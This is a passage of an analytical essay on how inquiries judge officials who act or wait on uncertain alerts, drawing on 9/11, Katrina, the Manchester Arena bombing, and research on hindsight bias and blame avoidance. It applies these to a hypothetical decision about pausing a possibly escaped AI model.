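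Meanwhile, another group of pilots was flying under the opposite rule. General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland, contacted the Secret Service after hearing second-hand that it wanted fighters. An agent relayed instructions by phone that a colleague said came from Cheney, to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this as "weapons free", which let the lead pilot decide whether to shoot. Pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards flew under that rule. Bush and Cheney indicated to the Commission that they had not known about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that the military's air-defence headquarters knew about them that morning.

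Wherley came closer than anyone else that day to acting on intent in the military sense. He received a purpose and let the person on the spot choose the means. But nobody had agreed the purpose in advance or set limits on it, and it reached him through two intermediaries. As a result, two sets of armed pilots circled the same city under contradictory rules. The commissioners set out the contrast but did not say whether Wherley had acted lawfully or wisely. None of his pilots fired. If one had hit the wrong plane, the commissioners would surely have found it harder to avoid that judgement.

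### Officials who waited

The Command Center that grounded all flights nationwide was much more hesitant about calling the military. At 9:32 a controller in Cleveland heard a hijacker on United 93 say there was a bomb on board. At about 9:36 Cleveland's staff asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The Command Center replied that people well above them had to make that decision. When it asked headquarters about it at 9:49, the person there answered "Oh, God, I don't know", then said that everybody had just left the room. United 93 crashed 14 minutes later. Nobody at headquarters ever asked the military for help with the flight.

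Managers seem to have regarded landing aircraft as their own job and calling in fighters as somebody else's. The engineer is in a similar position because she controls her company's runs but not the cloud provider's computers. She may act confidently on the runs yet fail to make an urgent call to the provider.

The commissioners said that headquarters had failed to pass on what it knew, but they did not claim that a request would have saved anyone. The plane could have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. Air-defence officials insisted that they would have shot it down before it got there. The commissioners were "not so sure", since the pilots over Washington did not know where the plane was, what the threat was, or that they could shoot. The passengers had probably prevented a worse disaster by fighting the hijackers.

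The House committee was harsher about Katrina. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) heard state and local officials ask for specific supplies on conference calls but did nothing, because they assumed written requests would follow. On the evening of the storm, FEMA official Marty Bahamonde saw from a helicopter that a levee had broken and phoned the agency's director, but White House staff did not regard the break as confirmed until about 6:30 the next morning. Ken Rapuano, a White House adviser, told the committee that earlier confirmation would have changed nothing. The committee disagreed, because water would keep coming through the broken levee and the city would have to be evacuated. The first federal decision to get buses came the day after the storm, when an official at the Superdome saw water reaching the stadium.

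The Select Committee concluded that "passivity did the most damage." It complained that officials had treated sparse or conflicting information as an excuse for inaction, and it held that leaders have to make decisions even on flawed information. An inquiry that took this approach would not be satisfied if an officer said he had waited because the alert was probably false.

The officials who waited had some reasonable arguments. Sending help unasked could divert it from people who needed it more, or waste millions of dollars on duplicates. FEMA staff had little practice at it, because nobody had properly exercised the catastrophe annex. Chertoff's department also argued that the annex was meant for disasters with little or no warning. In its chapter on the military, the committee found that the annex would have delayed active-duty troops even if Chertoff had invoked it, so his failure to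 invoke it looks less decisive than the committee's harshest passages suggest. Democratic leaders in the House had refused to appoint members to the committee, but its Republican members still criticized a Republican administration.

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at Manchester Arena. Firefighters did not reach the arena until two hours after the explosion, and only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. The fire service's duty liaison officer feared that a gunman was still at large and could not reach the police duty officer by telephone. He directed crews to a fire station further from the arena. Like the duty officer in the test case, he had alarming but doubtful information and nobody to ask.

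Sir John Saunders, the retired judge who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), strongly criticized the delay in the emergency response. He thought the emergency services should have assessed the risk together, which would have put more paramedics in the room where the bomb exploded (ASIS International). He found that 20 of the 22 victims had injuries they could not have survived (BBC News, 2022). Less cautious decisions might have made a difference for the other two, according to IFSEC Global. The city's chief fire officer nevertheless called the response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective", and the fire service has since given its incident commanders more discretion (Russel, *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*).

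### A duty officer who acted but told nobody

Inspector Dale Sexton, the police force duty officer in Manchester that night, took initial command from the control room. He declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to an armed terrorist moving through a crowd. There was no such attacker, but Saunders found that Sexton had been right to declare Plato, The Independent reports. Like Sliney, Sexton took a precaution against a danger that turned out not to exist, and the inquiry judged him on the information he had.

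Saunders criticized Sexton for then failing to tell the ambulance and fire services about the declaration or keep it under review. Sexton and others also failed to consider dividing the scene into zones according to danger. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists these omissions among 12 key failures. Sexton also failed to declare a major incident, which would have alerted other services to the scale of the attack.

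In May 2021 Sexton told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept the declaration secret. He explained that the rules would have made the area a "hot zone", and rescuers would have had to leave the injured untreated while armed police dealt with any gunman (Townsend, 2021, *Arena Inquiry hears police officer did not tell emergency crews terror response had been launched*). If that was his reasoning at the time, he was departing from the rules to serve their purpose, which was to save lives. A 2018 review by Lord Kerslake had praised the decision to let rescuers stay with the casualties.

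The inquiry did not accept the explanation. Saunders concluded that Sexton had overlooked telling the other services while he had too much to do. If Sexton had written down that night what he was withholding and why, his account would have had much stronger support. The same applies to an engineer who departs from a shutdown procedure because she thinks following it would defeat its purpose. If she doesn't write down her reason before she knows the result, an inquiry may conclude that she forgot the procedure.

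Sexton's employer, Greater Manchester Police, shared the blame. By 2017 it knew that such an attack could overwhelm the duty officer but had not taken adequate steps to prevent that overload, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*. A government that makes one officer assess an AI alert, call the company and the cloud provider, and look for a minister would be open to the same criticism.

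The 9/11 commissioners directed some of their sharpest criticism at what officials said afterwards. United 93 was still flying normally at 9:16, and air-defence officials did not hear that it had been hijacked until after it had crashed. In May 2003, they testified that they had learned of the hijacking at 9:16, which would have given them 47 minutes to respond. The Langley fighters took off because of a false report that Flight 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, but officials said the fighters had been sent to meet hijacked planes. No public timeline from the FAA or the Defense Department mentioned the false report. Tapes, logs and radar data showed that the officials' account was wrong. Launching the fighters on that report had been entirely reasonable, and officials could have defended the decision far more easily than their inaccurate account of it.

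### Judging a decision after learning the result

Anthony Hidden, the barrister who investigated the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London, warned critics about "the misleading light of hindsight". Experiments suggest that hindsight does distort judgment and that warning people about it does not help much.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. People who were not told a result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer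 as if they did not know the result, but what they had been told still swayed their estimates. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would call moderate.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether knowing the outcome affects judgements of blame. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. They gave a second group the same evidence, but added that the city had declined to pay and that a flood had followed. In this group, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Instructions to beware of hindsight made no significant difference.

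Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when the person judging it knows exactly what the decision-maker knew. It differs from hindsight bias, which changes how probable an event seems. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor operates on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

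The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 Americans and found a larger effect than the original, about 0.77 standard deviations. The effect persisted even among people who said the outcome should be irrelevant.

In other experiments, which used gambles, Baron and Hershey found that students also thought worse of a choice when the rejected option turned out well. An engineer who pauses a model needlessly could be judged the same way. When the alert proves false, everyone learns that the model could safely have kept running, and critics can compare the outage the pause caused with a night on which nothing would have gone wrong.

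Suppose hindsight leads an investigator to put the chance of a false alarm at 85%, when a fair reading of the evidence at the time was 70%. By the investigator's estimate, acting at once was worthwhile only if it would avert about 6.7 times the harm it caused if the alert was genuine, instead of 3.3 times. The investigator might sincerely conclude that the engineer had acted recklessly, although her decision was right on the evidence she had. If the alert had been genuine and she had waited, the same bias would have made the danger look obvious. Fear of either judgement could distort her decision, but if she acted on alerts with a 30% chance of being genuine, seven in ten would be false alarms and could lead to her being judged reckless.

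The outcome can be evidence about the quality of the decision, so considering it is not always a mistake. Suppose an investigator initially thinks two explanations are equally likely: the engineer correctly judged that the alert had a 30% chance of being real, or she misread evidence that supported only a 10% chance. A false alarm would occur 70% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. Learning that the alert was false should therefore raise the investigator's estimate that she misread the evidence only from 50% to about 56%. One needless pause is very weak evidence about her judgement, though ten in a row would be stronger evidence.

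These experiments are an imperfect guide to inquiries. Most participants were students or people recruited online, who read a few paragraphs and answered at once, whereas an inquiry may spend years on the evidence and hear from the people it might criticize. Experience offers only partial protection against hindsight bias, which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) found among 167 American federal magistrate judges. Outcome bias may also be weaker for harmless pauses than these figures suggest, because a death on the operating table is far more upsetting than an hour without software.

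Evidence from before the event protects against hindsight better than a promise to ignore the result. Forecasters had warned that a severe storm was coming, and an earlier exercise had simulated a flooded New Orleans. The House committee could therefore show that officials had known the danger, which makes its criticism harder to dismiss as hindsight. An engineer can create similar evidence by writing down how likely she thinks an alert is to be genuine, and why, before she finds out. Investigators could also give the original alert to experts who do not know how it turned out and ask them what they would have done.

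### Decisions that inquiries seldom examine

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so their reports are a misleading sample of decisions. If 300 of 1,000 alerts like the one in the test case are genuine, and officials act on half of the genuine alerts and half of the false ones, they will wait 500 times. In 350 of those cases the alert will be false and nothing will happen. Inquiries are most likely to examine the other 150. Someone who learned about waiting only from inquiries would think it always ended badly, although in this example it was harmless 70% of the time.

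OpenAI's review of its own conduct in the summer of 2026 has the same weakness. The company examined alerts that preceded a real breach, but did not publish a comparable study of alerts its staff had rightly dismissed.

Inquiries also tend not to examine needless action if it does little harm. During Katrina, military commanders sent troops to places that did not need them, and the head of the National Guard Bureau told the House committee that the numbers were "far in excess of what was required". He blamed television news for showing the same footage repeatedly. The committee largely agreed, and it was much less critical of these deployments than of help that arrived late.

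A needless action that does serious harm can also lead to an inquiry. In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration began vaccinating Americans against a swine flu pandemic that never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme, after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start, by committing to vaccinate everyone when they could have made the vaccine and waited for more evidence. They also thought officials should have planned when to reconsider. By that standard, an engineer should choose a short pause over a complete cut-off and set a time to look at the evidence again.

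The US Navy was more forgiving in a far worse case. In July 1988 the crew of the warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending, but the ship's recordings showed that it had been climbing. The Navy's investigators still recommended no disciplinary action against the captain, because they thought he had acted reasonably on what his crew told him during a battle. Anyone who acts on a false alarm would want to be judged by that standard. But the investigators were judging one of their own officers, and few of the victims' relatives would have regarded them as impartial.

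An AI shutdown that proved needless would probably attract more scrutiny than the surplus troops did, because it would anger a company and affect identifiable customers. Members of Congress questioned officials over the order that took Fable 5 offline, although nobody had shown that the model had caused a disaster. The Manchester and September 11 reports are therefore a better guide to how an inquiry would treat a precaution taken during a real AI attack than one taken when no attack occurred.

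In the test case, an inquiry would probably accept the engineer's decision to stop the company's own runs, even if the alert proved false, provided she recorded her reasons, told the people affected and kept the pause under review. It would probably criticize a duty officer who waited two hours for a minister without calling the company or the cloud provider. If either of them cut off a hospital's software over a false alarm, the inquiry would probably judge them more harshly than the evidence they had at 03:00 justified.

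## Why fear of blame makes officials wait

A duty officer who expects serious trouble for a needless shutdown, but much less for a two-hour delay, has a personal reason to wait even when the public would want him to act. Political scientists call this blame avoidance, which means acting to reduce the blame one may receive, whether or not doing so serves the public.

### Blame and credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Blame can also damage a duty officer's career and reputation, even though he doesn't face voters. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, apply the argument to officeholders in general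 and quote Weaver's warning that those who fail to avoid blame "are likely to find themselves unemployed".

Someone who stops a disaster early is especially unlikely to get credit for it. If the officer gets a model shut down before it spreads, his success could look much like a false alarm, because nobody sees the damage the model would have done and the company may argue that it would have done none.

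Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, treat blame as a combination of perceived avoidable harm and perceived responsibility. An official can therefore escape it by persuading people that little went wrong, or that somebody else was responsible. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, sorts the methods into three kinds:

- Presentational strategies influence what people think happened, through spin, excuses or keeping quiet.
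- Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example by handing a decision to another body.
- Policy strategies change how an organization works, for example through strict protocols that leave nobody with a choice to defend.

Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before the public starts blaming anyone, from reactive blame avoidance, which happens afterward. Agency and policy strategies are mostly anticipatory, because a new division of responsibility is unconvincing if it first appears after a disaster. Presentational strategies are mostly reactive. An emergency plan is therefore a likely place to find blame avoidance, since the people writing it have plenty of time to think about how it will look if things go wrong.

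### Escalation, vagueness and protocol

The officer can share responsibility most easily by asking somebody more senior. *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies* (Hajnal, 2005), a draft study of Hungarian central government, describes public managers who avoid decisions by pushing them to ever higher levels. On September 11, aviation staff who were asked about fighter jets replied that people well above them had to decide.

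In the test case nobody senior answers, but the officer can still spend the two hours trying to reach someone. This may be sensible, because a minister might be able to give him a legal power he lacks. The calls also leave a log he can use to defend having done nothing else. One way to tell these motives apart is to look at whom he phoned. The company's engineer can tell him more about the alert than any minister, but she can't take over responsibility for the decision.

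Superiors can protect themselves by keeping their intent vague. If "contain such a model" has no agreed meaning, the minister can say afterwards that the officer went too far or did too little. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that officeholders who delegate risky decisions are less likely to be associated with a bad result. Their example is officials who often rely on expert commissions to back up decisions to grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals.

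Vagueness can also be innocent, since nobody knows exactly what a runaway model will do. In *The Blame Game*, a review of Hood's book, Boerbaitz fairly complains that officials rarely admit to avoiding blame, so scholars in this field have to infer the motive from arrangements that may exist for good reasons.

A third method is to follow protocol to the letter. Resodihardjo (2023) explains in *Blame Games* that after a crisis, people can point to existing policies or standard procedures as an excuse or justification. An engineer required to pause "the relevant activity" might pause one run and leave a similar one going. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's lawyer could wait until the fifteenth day to report an incident and still meet the deadline.

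But a protocol can also make action the safe choice, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for an engineer with a doubtful alert.

Once an emergency becomes public, the organization has to explain itself. Hood and colleagues studied 106 responses by four heads of government to scandals about their personal conduct. To some extent the leaders retreated in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. A department might first call the alert routine, then say the company had withheld information, and only later admit that its own officer had waited too long. Only personal statements by the leaders had a systematic effect on the level of blame in the next day's press. Scandals about money and sex differ considerably from an AI emergency, but the pressure to deny first would probably be similar.

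### How often managers choose defensively

The best figures on everyday blame avoidance come from *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), a survey of 950 managers at all six levels of one large German public administration. It defined a decision as defensive when a manager passes over the best option for the organization and chooses another for self-protection. It asked managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

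Managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions. Four in five reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. These figures may be too low, because people tend to underreport such decisions even when researchers promise anonymity. Managers also passed the invitation down to their staff, so those who expected embarrassing answers could have withheld it.

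Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that looked for the causes of a failure instead of somebody to blame. The correlation was modest, at -0.31, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. Elected politicians directly influenced some managers' work, but those managers were no more defensive than the rest, which suggests that blame avoidance does not depend on being close to electoral politics. Some managers still named politics as a cause of defensive decisions. Artinger and colleagues suspect that these managers were using politicians as scapegoats.

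None of these decisions was made in an emergency. The managers' examples included keeping an underperforming colleague to avoid a row, or hiring a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted him. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and pressure from superiors for 19%. Most managers did not regard legal consequences as an important reason for their choices, so legal protection alone might not change their behaviour much.

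Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* uses Italian data on officials' liability insurance and the timing of public works tenders to study officials who do nothing for fear of personal loss. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) found no significant direct link between dedication to public service and defensive decisions among 144 German public financial managers. A sample of that size could miss a weak link, but choosing dedicated people for the night rota is probably not enough to prevent defensive decisions.

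### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm allowed by inaction. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, asked people about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In one version, he recommends a salad dressing containing something the opponent is allergic to. In another, the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. The player's motive and the result are the same in both versions, but many participants thought the recommendation was worse.

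Ritov and Baron (1990) asked participants about a disease that would kill ten in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill. Many refused the vaccine even when it would cause far fewer deaths than the disease. An officer deciding whether to shut down a model faces the same kind of choice, because the shutdown would certainly cause an outage but would prevent a larger harm from the model.

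Yeung and colleagues (2022) combined 21 samples and found a moderate average omission bias of about 0.45 standard deviations, though the estimate was imprecise. The effect was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in people's own decisions. So an officer might see little difference between causing harm and allowing it, but still expect others to blame him more for causing it.

The bias may be weaker when people judge somebody whose job is to prevent harm. Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people distinguished less between acts and omissions when the person they were judging held a position of responsibility. Unlike a passer-by, a duty officer who ignores an alert has failed to do his job.

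Recent events also change what counts as a normal response. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) described two football coaches whose teams had just lost. One changed his players, the other did not, and both teams lost again. Most participants thought the coach who had made no changes would feel more regret. The study measured predicted regret rather than blame, but officials who ignore an alert soon after a well-known AI incident would probably receive less sympathy than those who ignored the first alert.

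### When waiting is the safer choice for the officer

A simple rule shows how far personal blame can pull a decision away from the public interest. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, F the harm from acting on a false alarm and M the harm from missing a real emergency. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × F from acting and *p* × M from waiting. Acting therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than F/(F + M).

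The earlier arithmetic for the test case gives the same threshold, with F = C and M = H − C, where H is the harm the step averts and C is the harm it causes.

Suppose a false alarm would do the public 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency 99. The public would then want the officer to act whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1%. But suppose the officer expects 6 units of personal blame for a false alarm and 4 for a missed emergency. His threshold is then 6/10, or 60%. The table shows the effect of changing the blame he expects. All the numbers are invented.

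| Whose costs | F | M | Threshold | Choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | 1 | 99 | 1% | Act |
| The officer's | 6 | 4 | 60% | Wait |
| The officer's, with less blame for false alarms | 1 | 4 | 20% | Act |
| The officer's, with more blame for waiting | 6 | 24 | 20% | Act |
| The officer's, with both changes | 1 | 24 | 4% | Act |

At a 30% chance of an emergency, the officer's expected blame is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 units, if he waits and 0.7 × 6, or 4.2, if he acts, so he waits. The expected harm to the public is 29.7 if he waits and 0.7 if he acts. Even an officer who is no coward and judges the evidence correctly will wait if he expects people to blame him more for a false alarm than for a missed emergency.

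Forgiving false alarms and punishing delay both lower the officer's threshold to 20%, but they expose him to very different amounts of blame. If F is cut to 1, an officer who acts at 30% expects 0.7 units of blame. If M is raised to 24 instead, he expects 4.2 units even when he makes the right choice, which is more than he faced by waiting under the old arrangement. Sensible people would try to get off the rota, so forgiving false alarms seems the better place to start.

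Under the same rule, sharing responsibility may achieve little. If three officials split both kinds of blame equally, each faces 2 units for a false alarm and about 1.3 for a missed emergency. Everyone feels more comfortable, but the threshold is still 60%. If the log of unanswered calls halves the blame for waiting, from 4 to 2, the officer's threshold rises to 75%.

Officials may expect less blame for a missed emergency than for a needless shutdown, even though the inquiry into Hurricane Katrina concluded that passivity did the most damage. One reason is that it is obvious who ordered a shutdown, whereas responsibility for a missed emergency is usually shared among the company, the minister and everyone else who saw the alert. Officials also respond to the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame an inquiry would assign. If M is nearer 24 than 4, training officers with past inquiry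 reports could lower their threshold for acting without any change to the rules, though outcome bias against needless shutdowns pushes it up.

### When fear of blame is useful

The public's threshold is as low as 1% only if a shutdown does little harm. Cutting off customers, some of them hospitals, might do the public 40 units of harm if the alert is false, while waiting might do 60 if it is genuine. The public's threshold would then be 40%. At a 30% chance that the alert is genuine, the public would want the officer to wait, but an officer whose personal threshold had fallen to 20% would act. A government or company that forgave every false alarm equally would therefore encourage its staff to take the most disruptive steps too readily. It should forgive a short pause in an internal run much more easily than a needless cut-off of a hospital.

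Hood argues that blame can help establish who is responsible and that blame avoidance has positive as well as negative forms. According to Boerbaitz, Hood thinks a public exchange of accusations can teach people how government works. Hood also thinks officials may sometimes reorganize both to deflect blame and to work better. For example, a minister might give the duty officer more authority partly to distance herself from his mistakes, and the change could still speed up the country's response.

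Fear of blame also makes people check things. An engineer who knows she will have to justify cutting off customers has a reason to call a second person, look for a narrower step and record why she acted. Without that fear, little besides her own judgement would restrain an engineer who thinks even a 1% chance of disaster justifies switching everything off.

Fear of blame doesn't always make people wait. In a survey by Studdert and colleagues (2005), 93% of 824 American doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans. For them, doing more was often the safer choice. *Defensive decision making* (2021) measures defensive avoidance and defensive approach on separate scales.

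After a major AI disaster, fear of blame could make officials act too soon rather than wait. Resodihardjo notes that people attract more blame when a crisis recurs, because they could have learned from the first one. Before the first major AI disaster, officials may worry mainly about shutting down something harmless. Afterwards, they may fear being the person who let it happen again, and shut systems down on very weak evidence.

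The strongest objection to using blame as a restraint is that it hinders learning. Resodihardjo warns that people who expect to lose their jobs will not discuss their mistakes openly. An officer who thinks he misread an alert may say nothing, and the next officer will misread it too. That is a reason to make people explain needless shutdowns without treating each one as misconduct.

### Whether a written statement protects the person who follows it

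A signed statement of intent could reduce the blame an officer faces for a false alarm, because he can show that he did what the minister asked. But the minister could also use the statement to blame him. Research on the COVID-19 pandemic offers some evidence about this second possibility.

In *Blame avoidance in hard times*, Hinterleitner, Honegger and Sager (2022) examined seven press conferences that Switzerland's national government held between March and December 2020. They identified 172 remarks that shifted blame or responsibility to the cantons (regional governments), citizens or experts. For part of this period, emergency law let the national government impose uniform measures. Before and after, the government gave only "strategic guidance" and relied on the cantons to turn it into policy.

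Before emergency law, 52% of the blame-shifting remarks were aimed at the cantons. That share fell to 44% while the law was in force and rose to 67% afterwards. Citizens' share rose from 33% to 44% and then fell to 29%. When the federal government had visibly taken charge, it found the cantons harder to blame and blamed the public more. Hinterleitner and colleagues cite research on Greece and Turkey, where governments deflected blame in a similar way by presenting experts as the people making policy.

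The rise after emergency law ended is too large to be easily explained by chance. The smaller fall when emergency law began might be chance, since the first figure rests on 27 remarks at one press conference. A more serious problem is that the researchers counted subtle remarks as well as open accusations, including a statement that the cantons "are responsible for this". That may have been true under Swiss law, so some of the change reflects who actually held power.

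Even so, "strategic guidance" is uncomfortably close to pre-agreed intent. Hinterleitner and colleagues also assume that governments prefer to blame those who can do them little damage in return. A canton's elected leaders can hold their own press conference, but a duty officer usually can't, so he would be an easier target.

Naming the officer may increase his risk of being blamed. Bertelli and Van Ryzin, in *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance*, found in survey experiments that voters were more willing to overlook politicians' failures when they knew that a particular administrator was in charge. A valid delegation has to identify the officer's post, so the document that makes his order lawful could also make him easier to blame. Resodihardjo reports a related argument by Brändström and Kuipers that people tend to blame operational staff for an incident that seems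 isolated, but look to ministers when there is a pattern of failures. The first false alarm under a new plan would look isolated, so by this argument the blame would tend to fall on the officer.

Ministers also have reasons to stand by their staff. *Taking the Fall Beats Shifting Blame* reports that the public favours leaders who accept responsibility over those who deflect it. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Battle for Credit* uses a theoretical model to examine how a politician's criticism might affect an official's willingness to work. If a minister blames one duty officer to protect herself, the next may not act without her explicit authorization, which would defeat the purpose of agreeing her intent in advance.

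No study seems to have directly tested whether written intent reduces blame for a false alarm, though such a test would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe the same needless shutdown to two groups, tell only one group about the minister's signed statement, and ask both how much they blame the officer and the minister.

Until somebody does this, the wording is probably the best guide. The statement in the test case could increase both kinds of blame. A critic could say after a false alarm that the officer had ignored the preference for reversible steps, and after a missed emergency that he had ignored the instruction not to wait. If both kinds doubled, he would have more to fear, but his threshold would stay at 60%.

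A better statement would admit that most alerts will be false. The minister could write that she wants the officer to request a short pause whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a real escape, and that she expects up to nine in ten requests made at that level to prove unnecessary. After a false alarm, she could hardly claim to be surprised. If the officer ignored a 30% alert, he would have to explain why he had not followed a plain instruction. The wording would therefore lower F and raise M, which is why blame-avoiding ministers will dislike signing it.

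In the test case, fear of blame would probably lead the duty officer to keep phoning ministers when he should also be asking the cloud provider for help. The engineer is more likely to stop the company's own runs, because a false alarm there would have few consequences for her, especially under a rule that makes pausing the default. Her fear of cutting off customers is more useful, if it leads her to look for a narrower step rather than do nothing.

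## Who answers afterwards, and what protects those who acted in good faith

After a needless shutdown, a hospital that lost its software will want somebody to explain why. The duty officer made the choice, the minister signed the statement he was following, and her department decided to put one person on duty alone. Blaming only the officer gives ministers little reason to write better statements, while blaming only the minister gives officers less reason to be careful.

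### Who owes an account to whom

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor has to explain and justify his conduct. The forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences, though the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes a mistake usually has to leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

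In government, the duty officer answers to his managers, they answer to the minister, and the minister answers to Parliament. Courts can ask any of them whether the act was lawful. The engineer answers to her managers and the chief executive, who answers to the board. But nobody in that chain represents a patient whose hospital was a customer.

Publishing information does not fill this gap. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack was detailed, but Bovens would call it transparency rather than accountability, because its readers could not question or penalize the company. When members of Congress also asked for logs, the company replied without supplying them. A committee with subpoena power could have demanded the logs.

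Officials may also have to satisfy several forums that apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. They could satisfy an inquiry and then lose in court, as the Canadian government did after it used the Emergencies Act in February 2022 against protesters who were blocking streets and border crossings. The judge who led the public inquiry concluded a year later, with some reluctance, that the government had met the Act's threshold, but in January 2024 a Federal Court judge held that it had not.

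The person who signed the statement of intent is the easiest to overlook, because she may have signed it a year earlier and left office. Her successor would then answer to Parliament for the document without ever having discussed it with anyone. Bovens describes organizations as living with "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and an old statement of intent could easily become one of those decisions.

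### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In the test case, somebody set the alert's sensitivity, a lawyer may have drafted the phrase "such a model", and a hospital manager may have decided against paying for a backup.

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argues that investigators can often find responsible individuals by describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused the outage as a whole, but one person left hospitals off the list of customers to protect. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. A manager may not have foreseen which engineer would misread the statement, but any competent manager knows that tired people misread vague instructions.

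Even so, the harm may exceed what the individuals involved deserve blame for. Leaders often respond by publicly "taking responsibility." Thompson observes that they typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for others who were responsible.

The 9/11 Commission avoided the problem by declining to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson finds this political calculation understandable but thinks it weakened the report, because readers could not tell which jobs needed redesigning.

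Thompson would have independent investigators separate individual mistakes from structural faults, and would then make named overseers responsible for monitoring and correcting the structure. A department could appoint an official to keep the statement of intent current, test whether everyone on the rota reads it the same way, and tell the minister about any gaps. That official would be answerable if the statement was still vague a year later. The official could easily become a scapegoat, and should therefore be able to publish warnings, so that a minister who ignores one has to explain why.

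### Ministers and commanders

Ministerial responsibility sends the account upward. Outsiders question the minister, who answers for the whole department and deals with her subordinates internally.

After the Crichel Down affair of 1954, in which civil servants mishandled the sale of government-owned farmland, the British Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told MPs when ministers must defend their officials. Ministers must defend an official who carries out an explicit order or acts properly in accordance with their policy. They need not defend reprehensible conduct that they disapproved of and knew nothing about, but they must still account to Parliament for it. A signed statement of intent should count as ministerial policy, so the minister would have to defend a duty officer who applied it properly.

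In practice, ministers can avoid blame by separating policy from operations. After prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison in 1995, Home Secretary Michael Howard dismissed the head of the Prison Service, Derek Lewis, and maintained that he himself was responsible only for policy. A minister could use a statement of intent in the same way, accepting responsibility for the statement but not for how officials acted on it.

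Military law makes that escape harder. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The subordinates remain liable too. *Mission Command and Command Responsibility*, a British Army essay by O'Neill, begins with the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in Manila. Prosecutors had not charged him with ordering the killings or even knowing about them.

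O'Neill also discusses Baha Mousa, an Iraqi civilian who died in British custody in Basra in 2003. Corporal Donald Payne became the first British serviceman convicted of a war crime. A public inquiry accepted that Payne's commanding officer, Lieutenant Colonel George Mendonça, had not known about the violence, but held that he should have been alert to the possibility and found ways to discover it.

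The Australian inquiry into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan was more lenient with commanders, partly because it considered close supervision inconsistent with mission command, or leading by intent. White rejects that excuse in his Lieber Institute essay. He doesn't expect commanders to watch everything, but says they must act on warning signs and set up systems that would detect wrongdoing. He blames the failure in Afghanistan on a lack of the things mission command depends on, such as training and ethical leadership.

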